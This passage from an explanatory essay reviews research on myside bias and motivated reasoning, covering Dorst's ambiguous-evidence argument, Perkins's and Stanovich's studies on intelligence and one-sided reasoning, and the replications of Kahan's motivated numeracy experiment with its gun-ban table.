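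Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that models like the one of Alice and Bob can't account for such cases. Before Alice reads the studies, she doesn't know what they will find, and her possible later opinions must average out to her present 80 per cent. On standard Bayesian assumptions, nobody can reasonably expect new evidence to move her in a particular direction. If she did expect that, she should move already. Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks that people can reasonably expect it when evidence is ambiguous:

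1. Evidence is ambiguous when a reasonable person can't be sure how confident it ought to make her.
2. If she searches for something and finds it, her evidence is clear. If she doesn't find it, her evidence is ambiguous, because she may have missed something obvious.
3. On average, then, her confidence should rise a lot when the thing is there and fall only a little when it isn't.
4. She can still expect each search to make her beliefs more accurate, so it is reasonable to carry it out.
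5. Looking for flaws in a study is a search of this kind, and people are better at finding flaws in studies they disagree with.

A person who always chooses the search that seems most likely to teach her something will therefore tend to check studies that contradict her beliefs, and her opinion will drift in a direction she could have predicted.

Dorst illustrates this with a word puzzle. A fair coin decides whether a string has a solution, as P?A?ET does ("planet"). A player has seven seconds to look, and finds the word half the time when there is one. On the standard account, finding it makes her certain that a word exists, and failing to find it should lower her confidence to one third. Her average confidence is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 50 per cent, the same as before the search. But Dorst thinks that solvable strings tend to look like words, and that the player can respond to this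 without being sure that she has noticed it. Her confidence should then be two thirds when she has missed a word and one third when there is none, which raises the average to 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 58 per cent. She is closer to the truth than on the standard account when she misses a word, and equally close otherwise.

If she plays many rounds, forgetting each string but remembering how confident she was, she will become almost certain that more than half the coins produced a word. At the start she would have given that even odds.

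Dorst tested the idea by giving people four puzzles each. For half the people, a solvable puzzle meant that the coin had landed heads, and for the rest it meant tails. Afterwards, the first group's average estimate of the chance of heads was 57.7 per cent, and the second group's was 36.3 per cent. Groups that drew marbles from urns, where the evidence was clear, differed less. The experiment shows that searching for a solution can make people's opinions diverge even when they don't care about the answer, but not that their final opinions were reasonable.

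The argument depends heavily on how one judges a series of reasonable steps. Dorst admits that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she checked both sides evenly. To defend the long drift as well as the single step, he has to relax his standard of rationality and require each step to improve her accuracy only on the question she cares about. He suspects that a stricter standard, which also covered her opinions about what is rational, would rule the drift out. His player can't correct her answers one by one, because she doesn't know which are too high. But she knew from the start that she would end up almost certain of her conclusion whether or not it was true, which is a good reason not to trust that certainty. A reader who knows she has been checking only studies hostile to her view can also simply check some of the others.

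### Beliefs worth protecting

All these defences start from the beliefs a person already holds, and those beliefs may themselves come from earlier bias. In the table of trials, finding one flaw left the woman 54 per cent sure of her tablets if she discounted the unchecked trials and 82 per cent sure if she didn't. If she then reads another unfavourable trial that passes her check, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence from 54 to 21 per cent, or from 82 to 50. She treats the new trial correctly in both cases, but in the second her earlier mistake still leaves her too confident.

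Kelly has a similar worry about opinions that people pick up in childhood. A person may admit that her original reasons were poor and say that she has better ones now. But she may have those reasons, and lack the opposing ones, because she has believed the conclusion all along.

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, doubts that people even approximate Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs that matter to them. He thinks they have a "psychological immune system" that protects their view of themselves. In his account, the discomfort that Festinger described is greatest when a person identifies with the belief under attack, and it can lead her to reaffirm it. Evidence against an unimportant belief poses little threat, so people may leave the belief unchanged simply because that is easiest.

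Mandelbaum's main evidence is Batson's study of church students, in which believers who accepted an article debunking the New Testament reported stronger faith afterwards. He argues that nobody following Bayes' rule could do this. Jern and colleagues had offered a model in which a Christian expects others to attack her faith if it is true. An attack raises her confidence from 82 to 87 per cent on their figures. Their model could explain why a believer who thought the article was a malicious fake grew more devout. Mandelbaum rightly stresses that it is much less convincing for a believer who thought the article was true.

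But Batson did not randomly assign who accepted the article, so his result is weak evidence. Mandelbaum also cites the now discredited account of the 1954 flood prophecy, though he calls the evidence from such groups only suggestive. Haydar (2025) replies that the patterns Mandelbaum describes could come from a mind that follows Bayes' rule as well as its limited capacity allows.

Mandelbaum has better evidence that the strength of a belief matters. In a 1995 study of theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the views of people with strong opinions moved further apart after they read arguments for both sides, while those of people with weak opinions did not. Jern and colleagues concede that their models don't explain this. A psychological immune system would explain it, but another possible explanation is that people with strong opinions had read more about the assassination and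 had more objections ready.

### Telling defence from reasonable doubt

Unequal ratings don't show whether a person is defending a belief, because the two nurses would give them too. Researchers would learn more by describing a trial's design to her and asking, before she knows the result, how each possible result would change her mind. If she is 80 per cent sure of a belief and a favourable result would make her surer, an unfavourable one has to make her less sure. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green, which no background assumptions could make reasonable. Once the person has made her forecasts, researchers could reveal a randomly chosen result and see whether she changes her mind as she predicted.

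Researchers could also give people on both sides the same list of flaws and alternative explanations. If Kelly is right about why they disagree, the gap between their views should narrow. If it doesn't, they may have different background assumptions, which researchers would have to measure separately, or they may be protecting their beliefs.

Another test would compare two beliefs that a person holds with equal confidence, only one of which matters to her. The dissonance ratio has a term for how much a belief matters, but Bayes' rule does not. If she resists equally good evidence more strongly when it goes against the belief that matters to her, and she knows no more about that subject than about the other, the result would favor Mandelbaum's account.

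The simplest test is whether the woman with the tablets applies an objection to both sides. She dismissed the newspaper trial because it was small, but a friend could point out that the favourable trial from abroad was no bigger. If she then trusts the foreign trial less too, size was a genuine reason for doubting the newspaper trial. If she decides that size matters less after all, she was defending the tablets.

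## Listing reasons for and against one's own view

Bias can also affect the reasons people come up with themselves. If the woman with the herbal tablets listed every reason she could think of for and against their working, she might fill a page with points in their favour and add one objection. In the 1980s researchers collected lists like this from students and found that the more intelligent students gave more reasons for their own side but hardly any more for the other. In most later experiments, in which people judged evidence or policies, intelligence made no difference to the size of the bias.

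### Reasons on public questions

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes a series of these studies. Perkins, an education researcher at Harvard, finished the report in 1986, but it wasn't published until 2019, when a journal printed it for its historical interest. It may contain the first use of the term "myside bias".

Participants considered questions such as whether a freeze on nuclear weapons would make world war less likely. An ordinary person could think of several reasons on each side of every question without special knowledge. Participants gave a snap answer and then wrote down every thought they had, including points they might later reject. Judges counted the reasons on each side. Participants also took a short vocabulary test as a measure of intelligence.

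The largest sample was 99 students at a liberal arts college, an education school and a law school. Those with higher test scores gave more reasons for their own side, with a correlation of 0.37 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between test scores and the number of opposing reasons was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The judges found the same pattern when they rated the quality of each side's case instead of counting reasons. Perkins and two of his assistants, Michael Farady and Barbara Bushey, discussed the finding again in a 1991 chapter, but other psychologists took little notice of it for years.

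The students gave only about one opposing reason each, so there wasn't much variation for intelligence to explain. The law students gave about four reasons for their own side, compared with two or three in the other groups. If they also had the best vocabularies, which seems likely at a prestigious law school, part of the 0.37 correlation may reflect the difference between law students and everyone else. Among 36 high-school students, neither correlation was significant, though in a group that small a correlation had to be above about 0.33 to be significant.

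Schooling made even less difference than intelligence. In a 1985 study, Perkins compared first-year with fourth-year students in high school, college and graduate school. Each year of education added about a tenth of a reason. Adults who had left education several years earlier did about as well as students with similar schooling. The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example* mentions later evidence that higher education does reduce myside bias, although people who go further in education may have been less biased to begin with.

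### Asking for the other side

Someone who writes down one objection to her view may know several more. To test this, Perkins had an interviewer work individually with 20 high-school students. The students spent about ten minutes on their first lists of reasons, and nearly all said they had enough time. The interviewer then pressed them for more reasons on both sides, without suggesting any. Another 20 students, in classrooms, wrote one list as usual. They then wrote a second list, on a different question, after simply being told to give as many reasons as possible on both sides.

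| Average number of reasons | Own side | Opposing |
|---|---|---|
| Interview: first list | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Interview: added after prompts | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Classroom: first list | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Classroom: second list, after the request | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The interviewed students knew many more objections to their own view than they had written down. When they picked the two strongest opposing reasons, more than three-quarters of their choices were ones they had thought of only after prompting. For their own side the figure was about a fifth, because they had already written down most of their best points.

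Even so, only three of the 20 changed their answer. Of the other 17, five changed how confident they were, and four of those became more confident. Students with higher test scores were less likely to change either their answer or their confidence, and those who did tended to become more confident in their original view. This is some evidence for the amplification claim, but it depends on the eight students who changed.

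Prompting may also have changed which students found the most opposing reasons. Test scores correlated with the number of opposing reasons at −0.18 before prompting and 0.40 afterwards. With 20 students, the second correlation is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. If it is roughly right, intelligent students can find objections to their own views more easily than others can, but don't do so until somebody asks.

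Knowing that they should consider both sides did not seem to help the students. Before they saw the question, they had written advice on thinking well about important decisions, and five of them recommended weighing pros and cons. Those who offered the most advice gave a smaller share of opposing reasons in their first lists. Perkins thought the students might not have connected advice about decisions with a question about what is true. He also tried teaching students to consider the other side, which tests more directly whether the habit can be learned.

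### Banning a dangerous car

Keith Stanovich and Richard West, psychologists who have studied how intelligence relates to many kinds of bias, used tasks in which people judge a policy or an argument. Their 2008 paper, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reports seven studies. In one, American students read that the US Department of Transportation had found a particular German car to be eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They also read that the department was considering recommending a ban on its sale. The students then answered, on a six-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", whether the United States should ban the sale of the car and whether the car should be allowed on American streets like any other.

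Other students read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and learned that Germany was considering banning it. The figures were real ones for the Explorer. These students answered the same two questions about Germany. Each student saw only one version, so nobody could match their answers across the two.

| | German car in America | American car in Germany | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
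| Ban the sale | 78.4% | 51.4% | 27.0 points |
| Keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% | 34.5 points |

If opinions about the ban follow a bell curve, these gaps correspond to a d of roughly 0.75 and 0.9, about twice the average effect in social psychology. The gap was just as large among students who scored above the median on a measure of intelligence as among those who scored below it.

National loyalty may not explain the whole gap. Only one version named the car, and a student whose parents drive an Explorer may have other reasons to doubt that it is so dangerous. Some students may also have felt that Germany's roads were none of their business. But the idea that intelligent students were less biased is still hard to defend, because these other reasons would have to affect them more than the rest, by just enough to hide the difference.

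Intelligence does help when people are told to set their beliefs aside. In a typical logic task, people must assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health, which it does. The instructions say to ignore whether the statements are true, and more intelligent people are better at doing so. The car task has no such instruction. Stanovich and his colleagues suggest that intelligent people are better able to override their opinions but no more likely to notice when they need to.

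Part of this pattern also appears outside universities. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave 404 Canadian and American adults a reasoning test and six tasks that measure bias. People with higher scores were less swayed by their beliefs when judging logical arguments, but showed no sign of being less prone to self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. However, they did better on two tasks without a warning about bias, including one on whether an irrelevant number affects people's estimates, so the lack of a warning can't be the whole reason intelligence fails to reduce myside bias.

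### Equally biased or more biased

Taken alone, the 1980s lists support the amplification claim. Suppose one student gives three reasons for her view and one against it, while a more intelligent classmate gives five and one. The classmate's list is more lopsided, and Perkins concluded that intelligent students were somewhat more biased than others. But the classmate may just be better at thinking of things to say, and people can list more reasons for one side without giving those reasons more weight.

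Most other studies found a bias of the same size at every level of ability. In 2003 Maggie Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against propositions such as that students should pay the full cost of their university education. The students gave more arguments for their own side, but the imbalance was not related to their ability. The task was close to the original one, except that the instructions asked for both sides from the start.

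Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues had people criticise flawed experiments whose conclusions either suited or contradicted their opinions. People with better verbal ability reasoned better about both kinds of experiment, and everyone was harsher on the unwelcome ones. The extra harshness did not depend on ability, which is what the equal-bias claim predicts.

Students also graded other people's arguments about abortion, which experts had judged about equally good. Students of all ability levels gave higher grades to arguments they agreed with. The strength and content of a student's opinion predicted the size of the bias, but intelligence did not. The Wright Initiative quotes a similar conclusion from a 2007 study by Robyn Macpherson and Stanovich, who found "near zero correlations" between ability and myside bias in two tasks.

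Some of the evidence for the equal-bias claim is weaker than it appears. Stanovich and West also examined fifteen beliefs that suited the people who held them, such as smokers' doubts about the dangers of second-hand smoke. The more able half of the students did not show a smaller bias on any of the fifteen. That counts against the view that intelligence reduces bias, but it doesn't rule out a larger bias among the more able students. The studies that found a relationship close to zero between ability and bias are stronger evidence that the bias is equal.

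Most participants were also university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population does. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article by Stanovich's group for the British Psychological Society, limits its claim to such samples. A narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. If the correlation between intelligence and bias were 0.20 among people in general, it would be about 0.13 among students whose scores vary two-thirds as much, and a small study would often miss it. But a strong relationship in either direction should still have shown up somewhere, and several results were almost exactly zero.

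These results therefore favour the equal-bias claim for intelligence, at least among students who haven't been warned about bias. They don't contradict the finding that politically knowledgeable students scrutinised unwelcome arguments harder, because political knowledge is different from intelligence.

### Seeing bias in other people

In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich studied whether able people recognise their own biases. Students read descriptions of common biases, such as judging a decision by how it turned out, and rated how prone they and the average person were to each. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. This blind spot was somewhat larger among students with higher college-admission test scores and among those with higher cognitive reflection scores.

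The New Yorker reported the result under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the 2012 LessWrong discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* objected that the researchers had twice said most biases are weaker in able people. A larger blind spot is not the same as a larger bias, and someone who is less biased than average can say so without being mistaken.

In the 2012 study, students with larger blind spots were generally no less biased on the tasks themselves, so their performance did not justify seeing themselves as less biased than others. A 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, however, found no link between the blind spot and verbal test scores, and a slight negative link with mathematics scores. Both studies relied on self-reported test scores.

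Mandel and colleagues tested ability directly in two experiments, one with 653 adults and the other with the 404 who also did the bias tasks. The first used the same descriptions of biases as the 2015 study. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was 0.20 in both experiments, which is small and means that ability accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people in the blind spot.

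The two experiments produced the same figure for different reasons. In the first, able people rated themselves as less biased than other people rated themselves, but they rated the average person the same as others did. In the second, they rated themselves the same as other people rated themselves, but they rated the average person as more biased than others did. If able people were especially blind to their own faults, their self-ratings should have differed from other people's in both experiments.

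The way researchers ask the question may also create much of the blind spot. Participants typically read that psychologists have found a certain bias, then rate how much the average person shows it. Those who give a high rating are just repeating what they were told. The statement's implications for any one individual are less obvious, so people's ratings of themselves should vary more, and in both experiments they did. In an earlier study by Emily Pronin and colleagues, people rated themselves as less biased than the average American but, on nearly every bias, no less biased than one of their parents.

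The blind spot would still matter if it stopped people from correcting for their own habits, such as checking only unwelcome studies for flaws. It remains uncertain whether able people are worse at this, because the evidence is small and inconsistent.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered an explanation for why intelligence does so little to reduce myside bias. They argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. Someone trying to convince others needs reasons for her own view and can leave it to them to raise objections. On this theory myside bias helps people persuade, so there is no particular reason to expect intelligent people to have less of it.

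The theory predicts that a person who thinks alone about an opinion she already holds will mostly gather support for it, and may become surer without becoming more accurate. She should be better at finding fault with other people's arguments than with her own. Groups should therefore do well if their members disagree and want the right answer. If the members already agree, nobody has much motive to object, and discussion is likely to make their views more extreme.

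Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the second prediction in 2016. People solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then judged explanations that supposedly came from others, though one was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognize their own explanation rejected it, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

Groups can also do much better than individuals. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 per cent of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. At that individual rate, only about 40 per cent of such groups would be expected to contain anyone who could solve it alone, so discussion must have done more than spread one member's answer. But people can recognise the solution to a logic puzzle once someone explains it, and disputes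 over capital punishment usually have no such solution.

The main objection to the theory is that people also reason alone, to plan a journey or work out why a fire won't light, and these uses could have shaped reasoning as much as argument did. A skilled advocate should also prepare for objections, but the high-school students thought of fewer than one on average before anyone prompted them. Mercier and Sperber reply that in conversation it takes less effort to start with an obvious reason and improve it if the listener objects.

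People can weigh both sides of a question evenly without an opponent. Perkins recruited 39 adults who were struggling with a major decision, such as one about work, health or marriage. On average, they listed 4.7 reasons for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it. On the nuclear freeze, the same people gave an average of 2.5 reasons for their own side and 1.4 for the other. Perkins had chosen people who found their decision hard, and they had thought about it for far longer than about the freeze, so the results don't show that people usually weigh personal decisions evenly. They do suggest that one-sided reasoning depends more on having already taken a side than on being alone.

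These experiments cannot establish why reasoning evolved, and a wish to protect comfortable beliefs would also lead people to favour their own side. But the people who rejected their own arguments in the 2016 study were solving puzzles, where they had little pride or loyalty to protect. They had accepted weak arguments because the arguments were their own, which suggests that people can be too uncritical of their own reasoning even when the belief hardly matters to them.

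## The skin cream and gun ban experiment

Many tasks in the intelligence studies, such as the one about banning a dangerous car, had no correct answer. In the spring of 2013, Dan Kahan and three colleagues gave American adults a task that did have one, which was to interpret a small table of figures. When the figures were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers interpreted them more accurately than others. When the figures were about a gun ban, being good with numbers helped mainly if the right answer suited a person's politics, so the most numerate partisans were the most divided. The result became the best-known evidence for the amplification claim, but most later experiments have not reproduced it.

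### One table, four versions

For *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues recruited 1,111 adults through the polling firm YouGov and gave them a nine-question numeracy test. The average score was 3.7. Three of the questions came from the cognitive reflection test, so a high score reflected a habit of checking quick answers as well as skill with numbers.

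Each participant also read about one invented study. Some read that researchers had given a new cream to one group of patients with a rash but not to another, and had counted how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks. Others read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and that researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban over the following year. One version of the gun table had these figures:

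| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Total | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Participants saw only the first two columns of numbers. They had to choose whether cities with a ban were more likely than other cities to have a decrease or an increase in crime.

The correct way to read the table is to compare the shares of cities where crime rose. Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of those without, so the cities with a ban did better. The ban looks harmful at first glance because the largest number in the table, 223, is for cities that had a ban and more crime. People tend to compare it with the 75 cities with a ban where crime fell, which ignores the cities without a ban, or with the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose, which ignores the fact that more than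 twice as many cities had a ban as didn't. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

For the opposite version, the researchers swapped the column headings and kept the numbers the same. Crime now fell in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of those without one, so the right answer was that the cities with a ban did worse. The two skin cream tables used the same numbers and the same swap. Since the arithmetic was the same in all four tables, differences between the four groups had to come from the subject or from which answer was correct.

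Participants only had to say which result the figures supported, so their opinions of gun bans should not have affected their answers. Figures like these would not settle the argument over gun bans, because chance alone would produce a gap of nine points or more about one time in twenty, and cities that pass bans may differ from other cities in many ways.

### Where numeracy helped

Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer, a worse result than random guessing would produce. Even among the more numerate half, only 48 per cent got the skin cream problem right. About three-quarters of those who scored seven or more on the numeracy test, roughly the top tenth, got it right, and party made no meaningful difference. Only 57 per cent of these top scorers were right on the gun tables.

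Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely a typical liberal Democrat and a typical conservative Republican were to find the right answer with a numeracy score of three or seven. The right answer was welcome to the Democrat if crime had fallen with the ban, and to the Republican if it had risen. With a score of seven, partisans were 45 percentage points (plus or minus 14) more likely to find the right answer when it was welcome than when it was not. With a score of three, the gap was 25 points (plus or minus 10). The gap was 20 points (plus or minus 16) wider at the higher score.

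A 2013 working paper by Kahan and colleagues shows where the extra 20 points came from. The figures below are the percentage points that a score of seven rather than three added to a person's chance of being right about the gun ban.

| | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | 21 (± 16) | 3 (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (± 20) | 11 (± 20) |

Numerate partisans did better than less numerate ones when the answer pleased them and about the same when it didn't. None of the four estimates of numeracy's effect on accuracy is negative. Numeracy made nobody less accurate in this experiment, although the journalist Ezra Klein summed up Kahan's findings as "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them".

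The estimate of 20 extra points is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from 4 points, which would hardly matter, to 36. Only about a hundred people scored seven or more, and dividing them by subject, column heading and party leaves roughly a dozen in each group. The model also uses everyone else's answers, which makes the estimate more precise, but only if the model correctly describes how accuracy changes with numeracy.

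Kahan and colleagues were surprised that people of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the figures showed that crime had risen with the ban. The researchers suggest that many people in both parties already expected gun bans to fail.

### Protecting a place in the group

Kahan attributes the partisan gap to identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning that keeps a person's beliefs in line with those of her group. On a few public questions, factual beliefs have become a sign of which group a person belongs to. One voter's mistake about gun bans won't change the law or her own risk of being shot. But if she disagrees with her friends about guns, she may lose their trust, and perhaps even work. So it can benefit her to believe what they believe, whatever the evidence. Kahan and colleagues call this "expressive rationality", and add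 that it is disastrous for a society when everybody does it.

In this account, unwelcome evidence threatens a person's standing with other people, whereas Festinger's theory was about conflict among the person's own thoughts. Kahan and colleagues stress that such badges are rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. The woman with the herbal tablets might be embarrassed to admit she was wrong, but no party expects her to believe in them, so this account explains little about her case.

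The participants answered an online survey, where their friends would never see their answers, and this is an obvious difficulty for Kahan's explanation. He can reply that the process is unconscious, and that a habit learned in company may well carry over into private. It is also doubtful that protecting an identity always benefits the person. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, give the example of Americans whose conservative circles rejected the COVID-19 vaccines, and who could die if they went along with the group.

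The experiment was meant to separate this theory from a more familiar one, in which people disagree about risks because they are bad at understanding evidence. If that were the whole problem, numerate Democrats and Republicans should have given more similar answers than other partisans. Identity-protective cognition predicts the reverse, since numerate people have just as much reason to protect their place in the group and are better equipped to do it. Kahan and colleagues propose that this happens in four steps:

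1. The reader glances at the table and gets a first impression from one of the shortcuts. It is always wrong.
2. If the impression suits her politics, she accepts it and stops.
3. If it doesn't, she looks harder for another reading.
4. If she is numerate, she works out the percentages and finds the right answer, which is the one she wanted.

In the version above, a numerate supporter of gun control sees that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban. She dislikes that result, so she works out the proportions and finds that the ban looks effective after all. When the headings are swapped, the table shows that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban. This pleases her, so she doesn't work out the proportions and wrongly concludes that the ban works.

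This is selective scrutiny, and as with the woman who looked for flaws only in unfavourable trials, greater skill increases the effect of any imbalance in checking. Suppose 80 per cent of readers calculate after an unwelcome impression and 40 per cent after a welcome one, and that nobody gets the right answer by guessing. If a quarter of those who calculate succeed, 20 per cent of readers are right when the correct answer is welcome and 10 per cent when it isn't, a gap of 10 points. If three-quarters succeed, the figures are 60 and 30 per cent, a gap of 30 points.

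Selective calculation can't fully explain the 2013 data. People with a numeracy score of three had a gap of 25 points, though few of them could do the calculation, so some were probably guessing in their own side's favour. Kahan and colleagues point out that not everyone can have guessed this way, because the less numerate would then have been right as often as the numerate when the answer was welcome.

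### The argument over samples

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University students nine problems each, on subjects from affirmative action to fertiliser. They excluded 21 students from the main comparison because they had not seen every kind of problem. In the ordinary version of the task, students were about 25 points more accurate when the answer agreed with their politics, and the gap was almost identical for those with high and low numeracy scores. Ballarini and Sloman wrote in their summary that they had "failed to replicate" the numeracy effect.

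According to *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Kahan protested by email that it was misleading to speak of a failed replication when the two studies differed so much in size and in the range of their participants' politics and numeracy. Sloman conceded that his team could have called its study a "conceptual" replication, a test of the same idea by somewhat different methods, but stood by the result.

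Kahan had the stronger argument in this exchange. Only 1 per cent of the students called themselves conservative. Sloman thought that giving each student several problems partly made up for the small number of students. But in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website, Brandt (2017) explains that extra problems help mainly in comparing one problem with another. Researchers need plenty of both numerate and less numerate people to compare the two groups. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged in their paper that their sample may have been too small.

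Kahan and Peters answered with their own replication in 2017, which had 1,596 participants and found the effect again. They argued that a fair test needs a large, representative sample of Americans with the full range of politics and numeracy.

Sample size matters a great deal here because the original margin of error was 16 points. If the true difference is 20 points, even an exact repeat with 1,111 people would miss it about three times in ten. With 746 people, the margin would grow to about 20 points, and the study would miss the effect about half the time. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) had planned to include 1,600 people in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, but they ran out of money and had only 746.

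The participants, most of them British, read either the skin cream table or one about whether a strict entry policy made recent immigrants more or less radical. Egalitarians were less accurate when the figures showed that the strict policy worked, and people who favoured hierarchy were more accurate. This partisan gap did not grow with numeracy, and the estimates were far from significant. Besides having too few participants, the study included few who were really bad with numbers, since the average score on the numeracy test was 5.4 out of 7. The participants had also spent ten minutes researching the subject online before they saw the table.

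In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans the original numbers relabelled as results on face masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects or the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. They collected the answers in the last week of October 2020, just before a presidential election. Even so, Democrats and Republicans read every table about equally well. Numeracy did not increase partisan bias, but the study found no such bias to begin with, so it is weak evidence about whether numeracy would make it worse.

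People in that study still let their beliefs affect how they read the numbers. Another table, designed to be politically neutral, compared how often COVID-19 and influenza patients had a dry cough. 86 per cent of participants interpreted the table as showing that the cough was more common with COVID-19, whether or not it did. Beliefs unrelated to party can evidently produce the same kind of mistake.

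### Counting successes and failures

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted ten earlier attempts by independent researchers to find the numeracy effect. One succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The successful attempt was a 2020 study by Matthew Nurse and Will Grant, who gave 504 Australians a table about climate change.

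Ballarini and Sloman, Connor and colleagues, and Maguire and colleagues reported three of the failures. In a fourth, Thérèse Lind and colleagues asked Swedes about the effects of taking in refugees. Swedes with a global outlook were better at reading figures that showed immigration reducing crime, and those with a national outlook were better at reading figures that showed it increasing crime, but numeracy did not widen the difference. A fifth study, on COVID-19, tested the effect of incentives. In the sixth, Baker and colleagues (2020) varied the difficulty of the tables and again found a partisan gap of about the same size at every level of numeracy. But their tables were a poor test of Kahan's proposed mechanism, which depends on a misleading first impression, because the usual shortcuts often led to the right answer.

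Researchers disagree about how to classify some of the others. Stagnaro and colleagues list Emil Persson's *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while Maguire and colleagues, who include Persson, say it did not show the pattern. Connor and colleagues count two American successes that are not on the list of ten, one by Anthony Washburn and Linda Skitka and one by Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood. But Connor and colleagues use the phrase "motivated numeracy effect" loosely. They write that they reproduced it themselves, although the partisan gap in their data did not grow with numeracy. Some of the successes they count may therefore show only that partisans favour their own side.

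The ten studies also came from fewer separate groups than a simple count suggests. Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög, of Linköping University in Sweden, co-wrote four of them, and two of the original researchers ran the largest replication to report success. The studies up to 2022 were good evidence of a partisan gap on many subjects, but Kahan and Peters could still say that nobody else had run the right test of numeracy.

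### A larger American sample

Stagnaro and colleagues ran that test. In January 2022 they recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects its members at random from American households. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough to meet the earlier objection, and they preregistered the study.

Participants gave their opinion on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes, and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read a table that used the original numbers to compare cities that had adopted a policy on that subject with cities that had not. The researchers randomly decided which answer was correct.

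People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. Each unit on the researchers' numeracy scale raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and by 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. The interaction, which is the extra benefit of numeracy for welcome answers, was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If the true interaction were zero, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 94 per cent of the time (p = 0.94). The result was similar for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

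This is much stronger evidence than the earlier failures. All 2,355 people read a political table, compared with about 555 in 2013 if Kahan and colleagues divided their sample evenly between guns and skin cream. Having four times as many people should halve the margin of error, from roughly 16 points to 8. A study this large would very likely have detected an effect of 20 points across these subjects.

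The evidence on gun control alone is less decisive. Only about 470 people read that table, slightly fewer than in the original. People with below-median numeracy were right 19 points more often when the correct answer was welcome than when it was unwelcome, but the gap was only 2 points for those above the median. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The gap seemed to grow with numeracy only on taxation, and that could also be chance (p = 0.069). Results vary so much between groups of this size that it is risky to draw conclusions from any one of them, including the original.

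Kahan could still argue that the effect was real in 2013 and had faded by 2022, or that it needs a subject as heated as guns were then. The 2013 survey was done a few months after the Sandy Hook elementary school shooting put gun laws at the centre of American politics. But an effect that depends on the year and the subject would not support a general claim that numerate people are more biased.

A gap that stays the same at every level of skill also suggests a different mechanism. Suppose 9 people in 100 ignore the figures and choose the answer their side would like, while the other 91 try to read the table without regard to politics. If 35 per cent of the less numerate readers who try are correct, the less numerate group will be right 41 per cent of the time when the answer is welcome and 32 per cent when it isn't. If 60 per cent of the numerate readers who try are correct, their group will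 be right 64 per cent of the time when the answer is welcome and 55 per cent when it isn't. The gap is 9 points in both groups. Numerate people might instead be more even-handed than others about when they calculate, by just enough to offset their greater skill, but that would be quite a coincidence.

Later research has not renewed support for the amplification claim. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports that people judged invented studies in line with their attitudes, and that numerate people were better at distinguishing the studies' results. Numeracy did not significantly change how much people favoured their own side, though the data were too weak to show that it made no difference. Other recent experiments have used the table mainly to test ways of helping people read it. For instance, in *Overcoming ideology consistent biases*, Gustafsson relabelled the table as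 a study of Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism.

For numeracy, then, the evidence now favours the equal-bias claim, although numerate people's greater accuracy about unwelcome figures is a real benefit.

### Reasoning more, or reasoning badly

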